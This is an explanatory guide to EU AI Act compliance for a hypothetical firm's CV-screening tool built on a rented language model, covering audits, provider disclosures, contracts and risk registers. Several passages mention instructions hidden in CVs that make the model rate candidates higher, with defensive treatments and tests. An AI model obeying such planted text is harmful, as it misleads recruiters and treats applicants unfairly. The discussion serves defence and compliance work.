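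An independent auditor, in the stricter sense, has no business interest in a favourable result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules to secure this, among them disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify:

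| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several model versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view inside key systems, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
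| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw |

The costs are loose estimates, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only the two lower levels achievable in the near term. Hiring an outsider does not by itself produce much assurance. For example, an independent expert with three weeks of black-box access reaches AAL-1, where auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, and some other industries would not call this an audit.

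Independence requirements become stricter as the level rises. Ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures are enough at AAL-1, but at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Notified bodies under the AI Act would not meet the AAL-3 requirement, since the provider chooses and pays them. They do have to prove their competence, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains that applicants must state which assessment activities and AI technologies they claim to master. Nobody screens an auditor that the CV firm hires voluntarily, so the firm should ask for the same information.

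The CV firm has no use for a $300,000 audit that tests, for example, whether a model can help with cyberattacks. But it should tell its own auditor how the tool works in practice as well as handing over documents, or the result will be limited in the same way.

### What an audit report must state

A report that finds "no significant difference between men and women" is of little use if the reader cannot tell which model version the auditor tested, on whose applications, or who paid. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, compiled a list of such details from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts. A report should cover:

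- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they examined and for what purpose
- which methods they used and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- who selected and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work and how readers can ask for corrections

For all of these, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They should also say which changes, such as further fine-tuning, would make the result obsolete.

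Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None stated when its results would become obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, so a sound evaluation could still score badly.

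Laws and policies do little to change this. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including regulations, voluntary standards and company policies. The frameworks consistently required somebody to assess the models, but did not consistently specify who, when, how or for what. Eleven called for information about the auditors, eight about the integrity of the process, and only two for a statement of the auditors' access. The EU was one of those two, but its score rested partly on a draft of the Code of Practice, which concerns models. A provider of a hiring tool would have to adapt the list on its own.

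### New York's compulsory audit

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the CV tool recommended 480 of 1,200 men (40%) and 240 of 800 women (30%), the ratio for women would be 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish this figure and go on using the tool.

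For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that uses no such tool has nothing to publish, and an outsider cannot tell which employers use one. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results did not publish them.

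The law's narrow scope probably explains much of this. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice can easily decide it is exempt. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, and attributed the narrow definition to industry lobbying. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

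Weak enforcement made it easier to ignore the law. The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misdirected. Complaints are also a poor way to detect these violations because applicants rarely know that software assessed them.

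The AI Act closes some of these gaps. A tool that profiles candidates is not exempt just because a recruiter makes the final decision, and an authority can use the register to see which providers claim an exception. However, New York requires an outside auditor and a public result for every tool it covers, while the AI Act requires neither for the CV tool.

### An audit plan for the CV tool

The following plan would take the firm up to 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply. It includes a voluntary outside audit so that the firm is not the only one assessing its tool.

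| Layer | Auditor | Date | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider and model | The firm's compliance lead, from documents | January–February 2027 | List of permitted uses, known limitations and unanswered questions |
| The firm's own management | A contracted auditor who reports to the board | March–April 2027 | Findings against EN 18286, each with an owner and a deadline |
| Model as the tool uses it | The firm's engineers; a colleague from another team checks their work | May 2027 | Record of the model version and its results on the listed limitations |
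| Application before the deadline | An outside auditor who had no part in building or selling the tool | June–August 2027 | Report with all the details from *Audit Cards* |
| Management and application together | The firm, under internal control | September–November 2027 | Evidence of corrections, completed conformity assessment, monitoring plan |
| Application in use | Software every month, the outside auditor every year | From December 2027 | Monthly status report, annual audit report |

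The firm should finish the monitoring plan last, since the Commission's template is not due until September. If an employer also uses the tool for jobs in New York City, the outside auditor can calculate the impact ratios during the same visit, provided the data include race or ethnicity as well as sex. The employer would then have to publish a summary.

The outside audit should start no later than June. If the auditor reports in August that the tool underrates women, the firm has three months to find the cause, change the instructions or the model, and test the tool again.

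## Obtaining and checking what the model provider discloses

The audit plan for the CV tool starts with two months of reading the model provider's documents. Some are public, and the provider must give others to companies that build on its model. But much of the information that matters for hiring, such as how the provider dealt with bias in its training data, goes only to authorities unless the firm negotiates for it.

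### What the provider owes to whom

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the model provider's basic duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of what the provider's documents for authorities must contain at a minimum, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* does the same for documents meant for companies that build on the model.

| Document | Who gets it | Minimum content |
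|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI, Section 1) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training process, data, computing power, energy use |
| Information for customers (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build on the model | Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, inputs and outputs, licence, means of integration, type and origin of training data |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | A "sufficiently detailed" account that follows the AI Office's template |
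| Additional documentation for models with systemic risk (Annex XI, Section 2) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, system architecture |

The firm can ask for the Annex XII information before it signs a contract, because providers must also give it to companies that only intend to build on the model. It could request the documents from several suppliers and choose partly on that basis.

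Annex XII doesn't mention test results, error rates or bias. Article 53 more broadly requires that the information give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. If the firm asks how well the model reads Polish, it can cite this general duty but no specific item in the annex. The provider may reply that the details are a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects.

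Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. A firm that downloads an open model may receive less documentation than one that rents a closed model, although it can examine the model directly.

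The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The CV firm has no right to see the results, and most would be of little use to it because they concern much larger-scale dangers than unfair hiring.

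### The Model Documentation Form, field by field

A model provider can demonstrate compliance with these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few with systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a standard form and describes it as an easy way to compile the required information.

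Each field in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick marks for the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", meaning companies such as the CV firm. Model providers should give these companies their part without waiting for a request. Authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, either for itself or for a national authority. These are the fields that matter most for the CV tool:

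| Subject | What the CV firm gets | What only authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, list of public versions, release dates, any earlier model it is based on | Evidence of authenticity, such as the web address of the service |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable or unsuitable types of application | Nothing further |
| Size | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion parameters | The exact number (AI Office only) |
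| Origin of training data | Ticked categories such as web crawling or user data; how the provider cleaned and processed the data | How the provider obtained and selected the data |
| Coverage of the data | Type of data only, such as text or images | Subject areas, regions and languages |
| Bias | Nothing | Methods, if any, for addressing identifiable biases in the training data |
| Training | Nothing | Main steps, design choices, what the model is optimised for, computing power |

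In practice, the firm checks the fields on use first. If the acceptable use policy forbids screening job applicants, the firm needs a different model. The fields may not make clear whether a use is allowed, because the provider can list either the uses it intends or those it restricts, in about 200 words. An entry such as "productivity enhancement and data analysis" neither permits nor forbids ranking candidates, so the firm should get a written answer from the provider about its own product.

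The languages in the training data are listed in the authorities' column of the Form, not in the customer's part, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model was trained on much Polish text has to ask for that information or test the model. The firm also can't calculate the fine-tuning threshold described earlier, because it gets only a range for the number of parameters and isn't told the amount of data or the computing power.

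The division is most awkward for bias. National authorities can request the bias field through the AI Office to check a high-risk application that another company has built on the model. The authority examining the CV tool could therefore learn more about the model's safeguards than the firm that declared the tool compliant. But the authority would still get only a description of methods, with a recommended length of 200 words. The Form has no field for evaluation results, so it does not show whether the model rates men and women differently.

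### Public documents, customer documents and contracts

Many developers also publish a model card or system card when they release a model, describing it and reporting some of their own tests. Of the documents required by Article 53, only the training summary has to be public, so under the AI Act a developer largely decides what the card contains. The firm can check the card for limitations the developer has admitted. If the card mentions weaker performance in languages other than English, the firm can hardly claim later that it didn't know. A good result in the card is less useful, because the developer chose the test.

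The training summary can show broadly where the data came from. It is probably more useful to copyright holders than to an auditor of hiring software, who needs to know what the model does with a CV.

The customer documents are better evidence for facts that the provider controls, such as input limits, licence terms and permitted uses. The law sets their minimum content, and the provider must keep them up to date. If they are missing or plainly inadequate, the firm can complain to the AI Office. But the documents are general, because they are written for companies that build travel assistants as well as companies that screen applicants.

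A contract can cover the firm's particular application, and usually only a contract gives the firm a claim of its own if the supplier doesn't provide what it agreed to. A contract can also take rights away, for example by excluding any promise about accuracy, so the firm should read the supplier's standard terms alongside the sales material.

### What the written agreement can add

The firm and its model supplier need the written agreement under Article 25(4) once the high-risk rules apply to the tool. They can decide what the agreement contains, as long as it enables the application provider to comply.

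Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, goes through the application provider's duties one by one and proposes what a supplier might contribute to each. Applied to the CV tool, the proposals look like this:

| The firm's duty | What the supplier could agree to provide |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks it has identified, measures against them, and the scope of its tests |
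| Data governance (Article 10) | Composition of the datasets, known gaps, and results of bias assessments |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance, how it varies between kinds of input, what makes it worse, and how the supplier measured it |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Which logs it keeps of the tool's requests, and access to them when the firm suspects a problem |
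| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Notice of significant changes, newly found risks and updates |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Prompt answers, and news of incidents in other applications that use the same model |

Several of these go beyond the customer's part of the Form. The Form has no field for known data gaps or the results of bias assessments, so even authorities would not get them from it. Access to logs matters because a firm that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's records. If a recruiter reports an absurd assessment, the firm has its own record of what it sent and received, but it may need the supplier's logs to find out what happened in between.

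The agreement should name a contact on each side and require the supplier to report problems such as newly discovered weaknesses without being asked, because the firm can't ask about problems it doesn't know exist. The firm also needs the right to ask questions that arise from its own work, for example about an odd pattern in the assessments of Polish applicants, and a deadline for the supplier's answers.

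Article 25(4) requires a supplier to provide only what the application provider needs in order to comply, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Schnurr concludes that a supplier may decline a request unconnected to a specific duty, and suggests that the case for a request is stronger the more the model influences the application's risks. The CV firm has a strong case by this standard, because the model writes the assessment that recruiters read. A specific request, such as "we need your error rates by language for Article 15", will still work better than a general questionnaire.

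The firm is in a weaker position if it rents the model through a cloud platform that hosts other companies' models, because its contract is then with the platform and it may have none with the developer. Schnurr recommends that the platform obtain information from the developer and pass it along, and would limit the duty under Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk application. That limit is practical, since an application may depend on a dozen suppliers that its provider can't identify. But it would leave the CV firm with no claim against the only company that knows how the model was trained. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 largely leaves open what suppliers further up the supply chain owe each other. The firm should therefore have the platform promise to obtain answers from the developer, not just forward questions.

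Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no exception for such terms, and the proposal clearly favours suppliers on this point. The paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are Schnurr's own. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, which could show which reading it prefers.

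### Why providers withhold information

Model providers have several reasons to disclose less than their customers want. Source code, model parameters and internal documents can be trade secrets, and competitors could use detailed performance figures. Attackers could exploit a published weakness. A provider with thousands of customers would also spend a lot of time on broad or speculative questions, which might delay legitimate requests. Schnurr adds that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk applications at all if they consider the duty to share information uncertain or excessive.

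Security is a good reason not to publish a vulnerability, but a poor reason to keep it from customers. Suppose the provider knows that hidden text in a CV can make the model praise the candidate. Applicants will copy the exact wording if it is published, but the CV firm can't protect its tool if the provider tells nobody. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, accept that developers may leave vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable parties can see them. A confidentiality agreement would let the provider share the wording with the CV firm without making it public.

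A provider has a stronger claim to trade secrecy over the exact mixture of its training data than over a bias test. A competitor could learn something about building a model from the mixture, but hardly anything from knowing that the model rated identical CVs differently under male and female names. The law leaves some room for dispute, because the trade secrets clause in the amended Article 25, as the European Commission reproduces it, refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to paragraph 4, which contains the written agreement. But a recital emphasises that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, so the omission is a weak basis for the firm's case.

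If a supplier won't show a document to a customer, their contract can provide for a third party they both trust to examine it and confirm what it contains. The supplier could instead send the document to an authority, but Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) creates a duty towards the application provider, so the Commission would first have to explain when sending it to an authority fulfils that duty.

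### How much providers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other institutions have scored model developers on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of these scores, covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40. The companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training and about what happens with their models after release.

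The two averages are not directly comparable, although Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents the difference as a marked decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. These changes may account for some of the 18-point drop. Both averages are low, which is more informative than the change between them.

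A German study, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the AI Act's requirements. To help public authorities choose a language model, the researchers took 21 questions from the Code's transparency chapter and the Model Documentation Form. They tried to answer each question for 39 models from 13 providers, using only official websites, model cards and technical publications. Each answer scored 0 if there was no information, 1 if it was partial and 2 if it was clear and verifiable, so a model could score at most 42.

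The models' total scores ranged from 18 to 38. Most models had good documentation of their identity, architecture and means of access, but little on safeguards for training data or on bias. Documentation of computing power and energy scored lowest, averaging 11.5% of the possible points, and providers gave no figure for the energy used in training for 33 of the 39 models. The lack of information on bias affects a hiring tool much more than the lack of energy figures, which hardly matters there.

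Providers that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher than the others, mainly because they published more about intended uses and deployment. This fits the Form, which gives customers those fields and authorities most of the rest. A low score doesn't prove a breach, since a provider may give customers documents that it doesn't publish. Dalerci and colleagues collected their data between March and May 2026, before the AI Office could enforce the rules. Their questions don't cover whether training summaries follow the official template.

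Even counting disclosures takes judgement. The team had software score the same sources independently, and its scores differed from the human ones on 27.4% of the 819 items. After the researchers corrected errors and wrote clearer scoring notes, 16.2% still differed. A one- or two-point gap between two models is therefore no reason to prefer one of them. The CV firm would learn more from the answers to the questions on bias and data than from the total score.

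### Whether the disclosures are accurate

Both studies measure whether information exists, so a provider could score well with documents that are wrong, or with true statements that leave out inconvenient cases. Somebody has to see what the provider held back to detect this.

Suppose a provider reports that its model rated short CVs the same under male and female names, but leaves out a second test in which the model rated long CVs differently depending on the name. The firm would overestimate how evenly the model treats candidates, even though every published sentence was true.

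The firm should ask which tests the provider ran but didn't publish, and whether anyone independent has seen the results. If the provider refuses to answer, the firm has reason to give the published results less weight, though a refusal doesn't prove that the withheld results are bad.

The European Commission can demand more access to a model than any customer can. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it may do so when it evaluates a model, including access to the parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have and require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. It may appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. If a complaint from a company such as the CV firm leads to formal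 proceedings, the Commission must let that company comment before it decides to close them without a fine. The Commission can use these powers to investigate a serious suspicion, but a small firm can't expect an evaluation of its supplier in time for its own deadline.

The firm can run its own checks at lower cost. It can compare the provider's documents for contradictions, such as a sales page that recommends the model for recruitment and a policy that forbids that use. It can also test claims that don't require access to the model's internals. If the documents give a maximum input length, an engineer can send a CV of that length with an important qualification on the last page and see whether the assessment mentions it. For a claim such as "performs well in Polish", the firm should ask which test the provider used, how many items it had and which version of the model was tested. Whether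 the firm is now using that version is a separate question about changes to the model.

### The request list for the CV tool

The firm can send its request in early January 2027 with a deadline at the end of the month, leaving February for follow-up questions. It should state which duty each question serves. It should also keep the questions, the replies (including refusals) and the dates, because an authority may later ask why it relied on a model it knew so little about. Anything left in the last column of this list becomes an open item in the risk assessment.

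| Subject | Public: look it up | Ask the provider | Likely to remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Acceptable use policy, standard terms | Written confirmation that the firm may use the model to assess job applicants in the EU | Whether the provider will change its policy later |
| Basic documentation | Model or system card | The customer's part of the Model Documentation Form, with its date and version number | Exact size and computing power |
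| Training data | Summary of training content | Main languages and regions, known gaps, and any use of CVs or hiring decisions | The full composition of the data |
| Bias | Any published tests | Methods and results of tests for differences by sex, ethnic origin and age, including unfavourable results | Biases for which the provider never tested |
| Performance | Benchmark scores | Error rates by language and document length, and known causes of errors | Accuracy on the employers' own vacancies, until the firm measures it |
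| Security | General description of safeguards | Known ways to manipulate assessments through text in a CV, under a confidentiality agreement | Weaknesses that nobody has found or reported |
| Logs | Data retention policy | Which records the provider keeps of the tool's requests, for how long, and how the firm can obtain them | Internal records that the provider refuses to share |
| Changes and incidents | Release notes, status page | A named contact, advance notice of changes, and reports of serious incidents in other applications | Incidents that other customers kept to themselves |

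## Turning provider disclosures into a risk assessment of the application

By the end of February 2027, the firm with the CV tool should have its model supplier's replies and a list of the questions the supplier left unanswered. These documents describe the model, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires the firm to assess how its own product could harm people. Much of that depends on things the supplier doesn't know, such as the firm's instructions to the model and how long recruiters look at each candidate.

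### The process under Article 9

The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out a process that the provider must run for as long as the product exists:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
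2. Estimate these risks, both for the intended use and for misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. Treat them. The provider removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, controls those it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.
4. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the product as a whole.
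5. Repeat the process regularly, using data from monitoring after release.

The intended use includes whatever the provider promises in its sales material. If the firm advertises a shortlist "in seconds", it can hardly classify recruiters' hasty decisions as misuse. The firm must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if an employer uses it to select apprentices.

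Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. When a firm rents its model, bias from the model's training rarely falls outside this limit, because the firm chose the model, writes the instructions and decides what recruiters see.

Before release, the firm has to test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it defined in advance. The European standard for this process, prEN 18228, is still under development. For now, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) bases its checks on international standards such as ISO/IEC 23894, which carry no presumption of conformity.

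Few companies seem to have done this kind of assessment. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, mostly before any guidance on the Act existed. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection and technical, legal and business risks, and some also checked for bias. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to engage in work, which is surely the right a hiring tool affects most directly.

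### Why a result for the model doesn't carry over

Suppose the supplier reports that its model gave identical CVs the same rating under male and female names, and the firm instructs the model to value uninterrupted employment. Women interrupt their careers to care for children more often than men do, so the tool could rate women lower on average even if the supplier's result is correct and the model ignores names completely.

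The same model error can cause different harm depending on the rest of the application. An invented qualification does little damage in a product that helps applicants improve their own CVs, because they will notice it, but a recruiter who has never met the applicant may miss it. If the CV tool retrieves an employer's notes on past hires and gives them to the model as examples, the model can reproduce the employer's old preferences. If the tool can send rejection emails, an error may reach the applicant before anyone can correct it.

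The supplier's result can also make the tool look riskier than it is. A model that misses details in long reports may be reliable in a tool that accepts only two-page CVs.

### From a disclosed fact to a decision

For each fact in the supplier's documents, the firm should write down the exact claim, the conditions under which the supplier tested it, and any difference between those conditions and the CV tool that could change the result. It can then accept the claim, test it again, limit the use of the tool, or record the matter as unknown. With invented replies from the supplier, the worksheet might begin like this:

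| Supplier's claim | How the supplier tested it | What differs in the CV tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts inputs of up to 300 pages | Technical limit that the supplier sets itself | Nothing important, since CVs are much shorter | Accept |
| It performs well in Polish | Multiple-choice exam questions | Free text, Polish job titles and qualifications | Test again |
| It is less reliable in Lithuanian | The same exam, with a much lower score | No reason to expect better results with CVs | Limit the use |
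| It resists most instructions hidden in documents | Not stated | Impossible to say | Record as unknown |

A good claim about a different model version belongs under "test again", even if the conditions match closely. If the firm limited the tool's use by rejecting Lithuanian CVs, those applicants would have no chance of a job instead of an unreliable assessment, so the firm should send their applications to a recruiter who reads Lithuanian.

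An unknown stays in the risk register with an owner and a next review date. Without the entry, someone reading the file could take the supplier's silence to mean there was no problem. Barrett and colleagues, who write mainly for model developers, advise them to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.

### When the supplier discloses nothing

If a disclosure is missing, the firm still has to decide what to do, and the best response depends on who can supply the missing information. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation in the supply chain take on the risk tasks for which it has the information or ability, or has much more of either than the other organisations.

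If the supplier has no error rates for CVs, the firm can run a test to measure them, because it has CVs and the supplier probably doesn't. Nobody can list every wording that might manipulate the model, so the firm needs a safeguard that limits what a manipulated assessment can do. Only the supplier knows when it will change the model, but the firm can require advance notice in the contract.

Some gaps are reasons not to deploy, such as a missing permission to screen job applicants. The firm should also not deploy if a possible harm is severe and the firm can neither test for it nor contain it. Management should therefore review the open items when deciding whether to release the tool, and a manager who releases it despite them should sign to accept responsibility for them.

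### Lists of questions

Risk assessors often start from a list of questions so that they don't have to think of every hazard themselves. An early example for AI is *Responsible AI Question Bank*, by Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks, merged those that overlapped, and revised the list after interviews with people from eight AI projects. They also added questions based on the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The final version has 245 questions grouped under eight ethical principles.

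Each question is meant for a particular level of staff and stage of development. On transparency, for example, a senior manager says whether all users can understand the outcome, a project manager says whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer says whether the team looked for the simplest model that would work. The detailed answers are supposed to support the general one. If the CV firm's director says that the tool is fair but the engineers have only the supplier's test with swapped names, following the links between the levels should reveal that the evidence is weak.

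Most of the questions take a yes-or-no answer. Lee and colleagues warn that this can encourage people to tick boxes, and they ask for evidence with each answer. The coverage is also uneven, with 57 questions on accountability and only four on contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a result such as a rejected application.

A newer list fits the CV tool much better. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on questions for hiring tools that use another company's model without fine-tuning it. The list breaks the Act's requirements into 94 items with 488 questions. One question is whether the provider has analysed the risks from limited transparency and from model updates outside its control. Another is which parts of a CV the provider assumes will predict job performance.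 As evidence for that answer, Punzi and colleagues suggest removing one attribute at a time from a CV and checking whether the score changes. This works even with a closed model, unlike methods that calculate an attribute's influence from inside the model.

At ten minutes per question, the firm would need about 81 hours, or two working weeks, to answer all 488 questions. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the list with users, so it's unclear whether answering every question uncovers more risks than spending the same time on testing. Neither list specifies how much risk is acceptable.

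### Can anyone estimate harm to a right?

The Act's definition of risk reads like a formula, but it also applies to rights such as non-discrimination and privacy. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines what happens when someone tries to put values into that formula.

Probability depends first on whether the event is an error in one applicant's CV summary or at least one error in a month. If 2% of the tool's summaries contain an invented fact, the risk per applicant is 2%, which is the figure a firm that wants to look safe will quote. With 2,000 applications a month, about 40 summaries will be wrong, and at least one error is practically certain.

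The estimate also depends on how the firm treats harms it hasn't observed. Suppose it checks a random sample of summaries and finds no invented facts. Someone who relies only on observed frequency may estimate the error rate at zero. A Bayesian combines the observations with a prior assumption, for example that every error rate was equally likely before the test. A cautious assessor might use the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, here the highest error rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For a month with 2,000 applications, the three methods give these numbers of wrong summaries:

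| Summaries checked, all correct | Observed frequency | Bayesian estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 91 | 278 |
| 200 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

A firm that uses the first method has no reason to check more than 20 summaries, since checking more can only make its estimate worse. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking" and recommend estimating risk under several interpretations. Under internal control, the CV firm chooses its own method, so it could easily do this without noticing. Using the upper bound would give the firm a reason to test more.

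Severity is harder to estimate because rights have no common unit. In 2021, the Commission considered it impossible to quantify the effects of AI on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts sometimes award damages, such as the €400 that the Commission had to pay a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad, but that figure is no guide to the severity of losing a job interview. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as courts do when they decide which of two competing interests weighs more.

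The usual way to combine the two parts is expected risk, which multiplies the probability *P* of each harmful event *E* by its severity *s* and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A very severe but rare harm can come out as a low risk. The formula also makes no sense with ranks, because a harm with rank 4 isn't twice as bad as one with rank 2. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first and probability second. It bans some practices outright, however rarely they would cause harm. They also think the Act balances the risk against the purpose of the system and the burden of regulation. Their argument is mostly about how the Act sorts systems into risk classes, but a firm can use the same order to rank the entries in its register.

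Some legal scholars object to any such assessment because they see rights as limits on what companies and authorities may do, and consider it contradictory to measure a right's value. Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already have to judge how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate, and that the Act can't match duties to risks without some measurement.

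For a hiring tool, the critics have the stronger argument about severity. The firm can and should count how often the tool makes a mistake, but rejecting a woman because of her gender is unlawful even if it happens to only one applicant in a thousand. The firm should therefore keep probability and severity in separate columns, never multiply them, and start with the most severe harms.

### What the deployer's assessment adds

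The firm assesses the tool for all its customers. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess, before they start using a system, how their own use will affect fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* contains the amended text. For almost all uses in Annex III, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A municipality that buys the CV tool therefore has to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not.

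The assessment describes:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks to them, taking into account the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what happens if a risk materialises, including internal responsibilities and complaints

The firm lacks much of this information. It may know that the tool is less accurate with foreign qualifications, but only the municipality knows that a third of the applicants for its care jobs trained abroad, or that one recruiter handles all of them. The deployer may rely on an assessment the provider has already done. That saves work, but a municipality that only copies the firm's document would leave out the local facts that justify a second assessment.

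The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office, and update the assessment when the facts in it change. Since the 2026 amendment, the deployer may refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or copy them into this assessment. A standard DPIA template is also being prepared, as Liebermann (2026) reported in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*.

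*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The example supports the complaint about scope, since a private employer that runs 24,000 applications a year through the tool is exempt, while a village council with 50 is not. The firm could reduce this gap by sending every customer a short form with the six points above. The answers would also help with the firm's own assessment under Article 9.

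### Four rows of the risk register

The supplier's replies in this extract are again fictional. The firm ranks the first three risks as severe because they could keep an applicant from getting an interview, and the fourth makes those three worse.

| Risk | Disclosure used | Gap | Treatment | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment by gender | Equal ratings for short English CVs with male and female names | Career breaks, part-time work, longer CVs, the firm's instructions | Hide names from the model; remove the instruction to value uninterrupted employment | Compare paired CVs with and without a career break, and recommendation rates for men and women |
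| Invented facts in a CV summary | Unsupported statements in 2% of summaries of news articles | No results for CVs; no figure for omitted facts | Link every statement to a passage in the CV and delete those without one | Compare a random sample of summaries with the original CVs |
| Instructions hidden in a CV | Examples of successful wordings, under a confidentiality agreement | Test conditions; new wordings; text that only the software can read | Pass on only visible text; give the model no access to email or other CVs; flag suspicious text | Insert known and new instructions into weak CVs and see whether their ratings rise |
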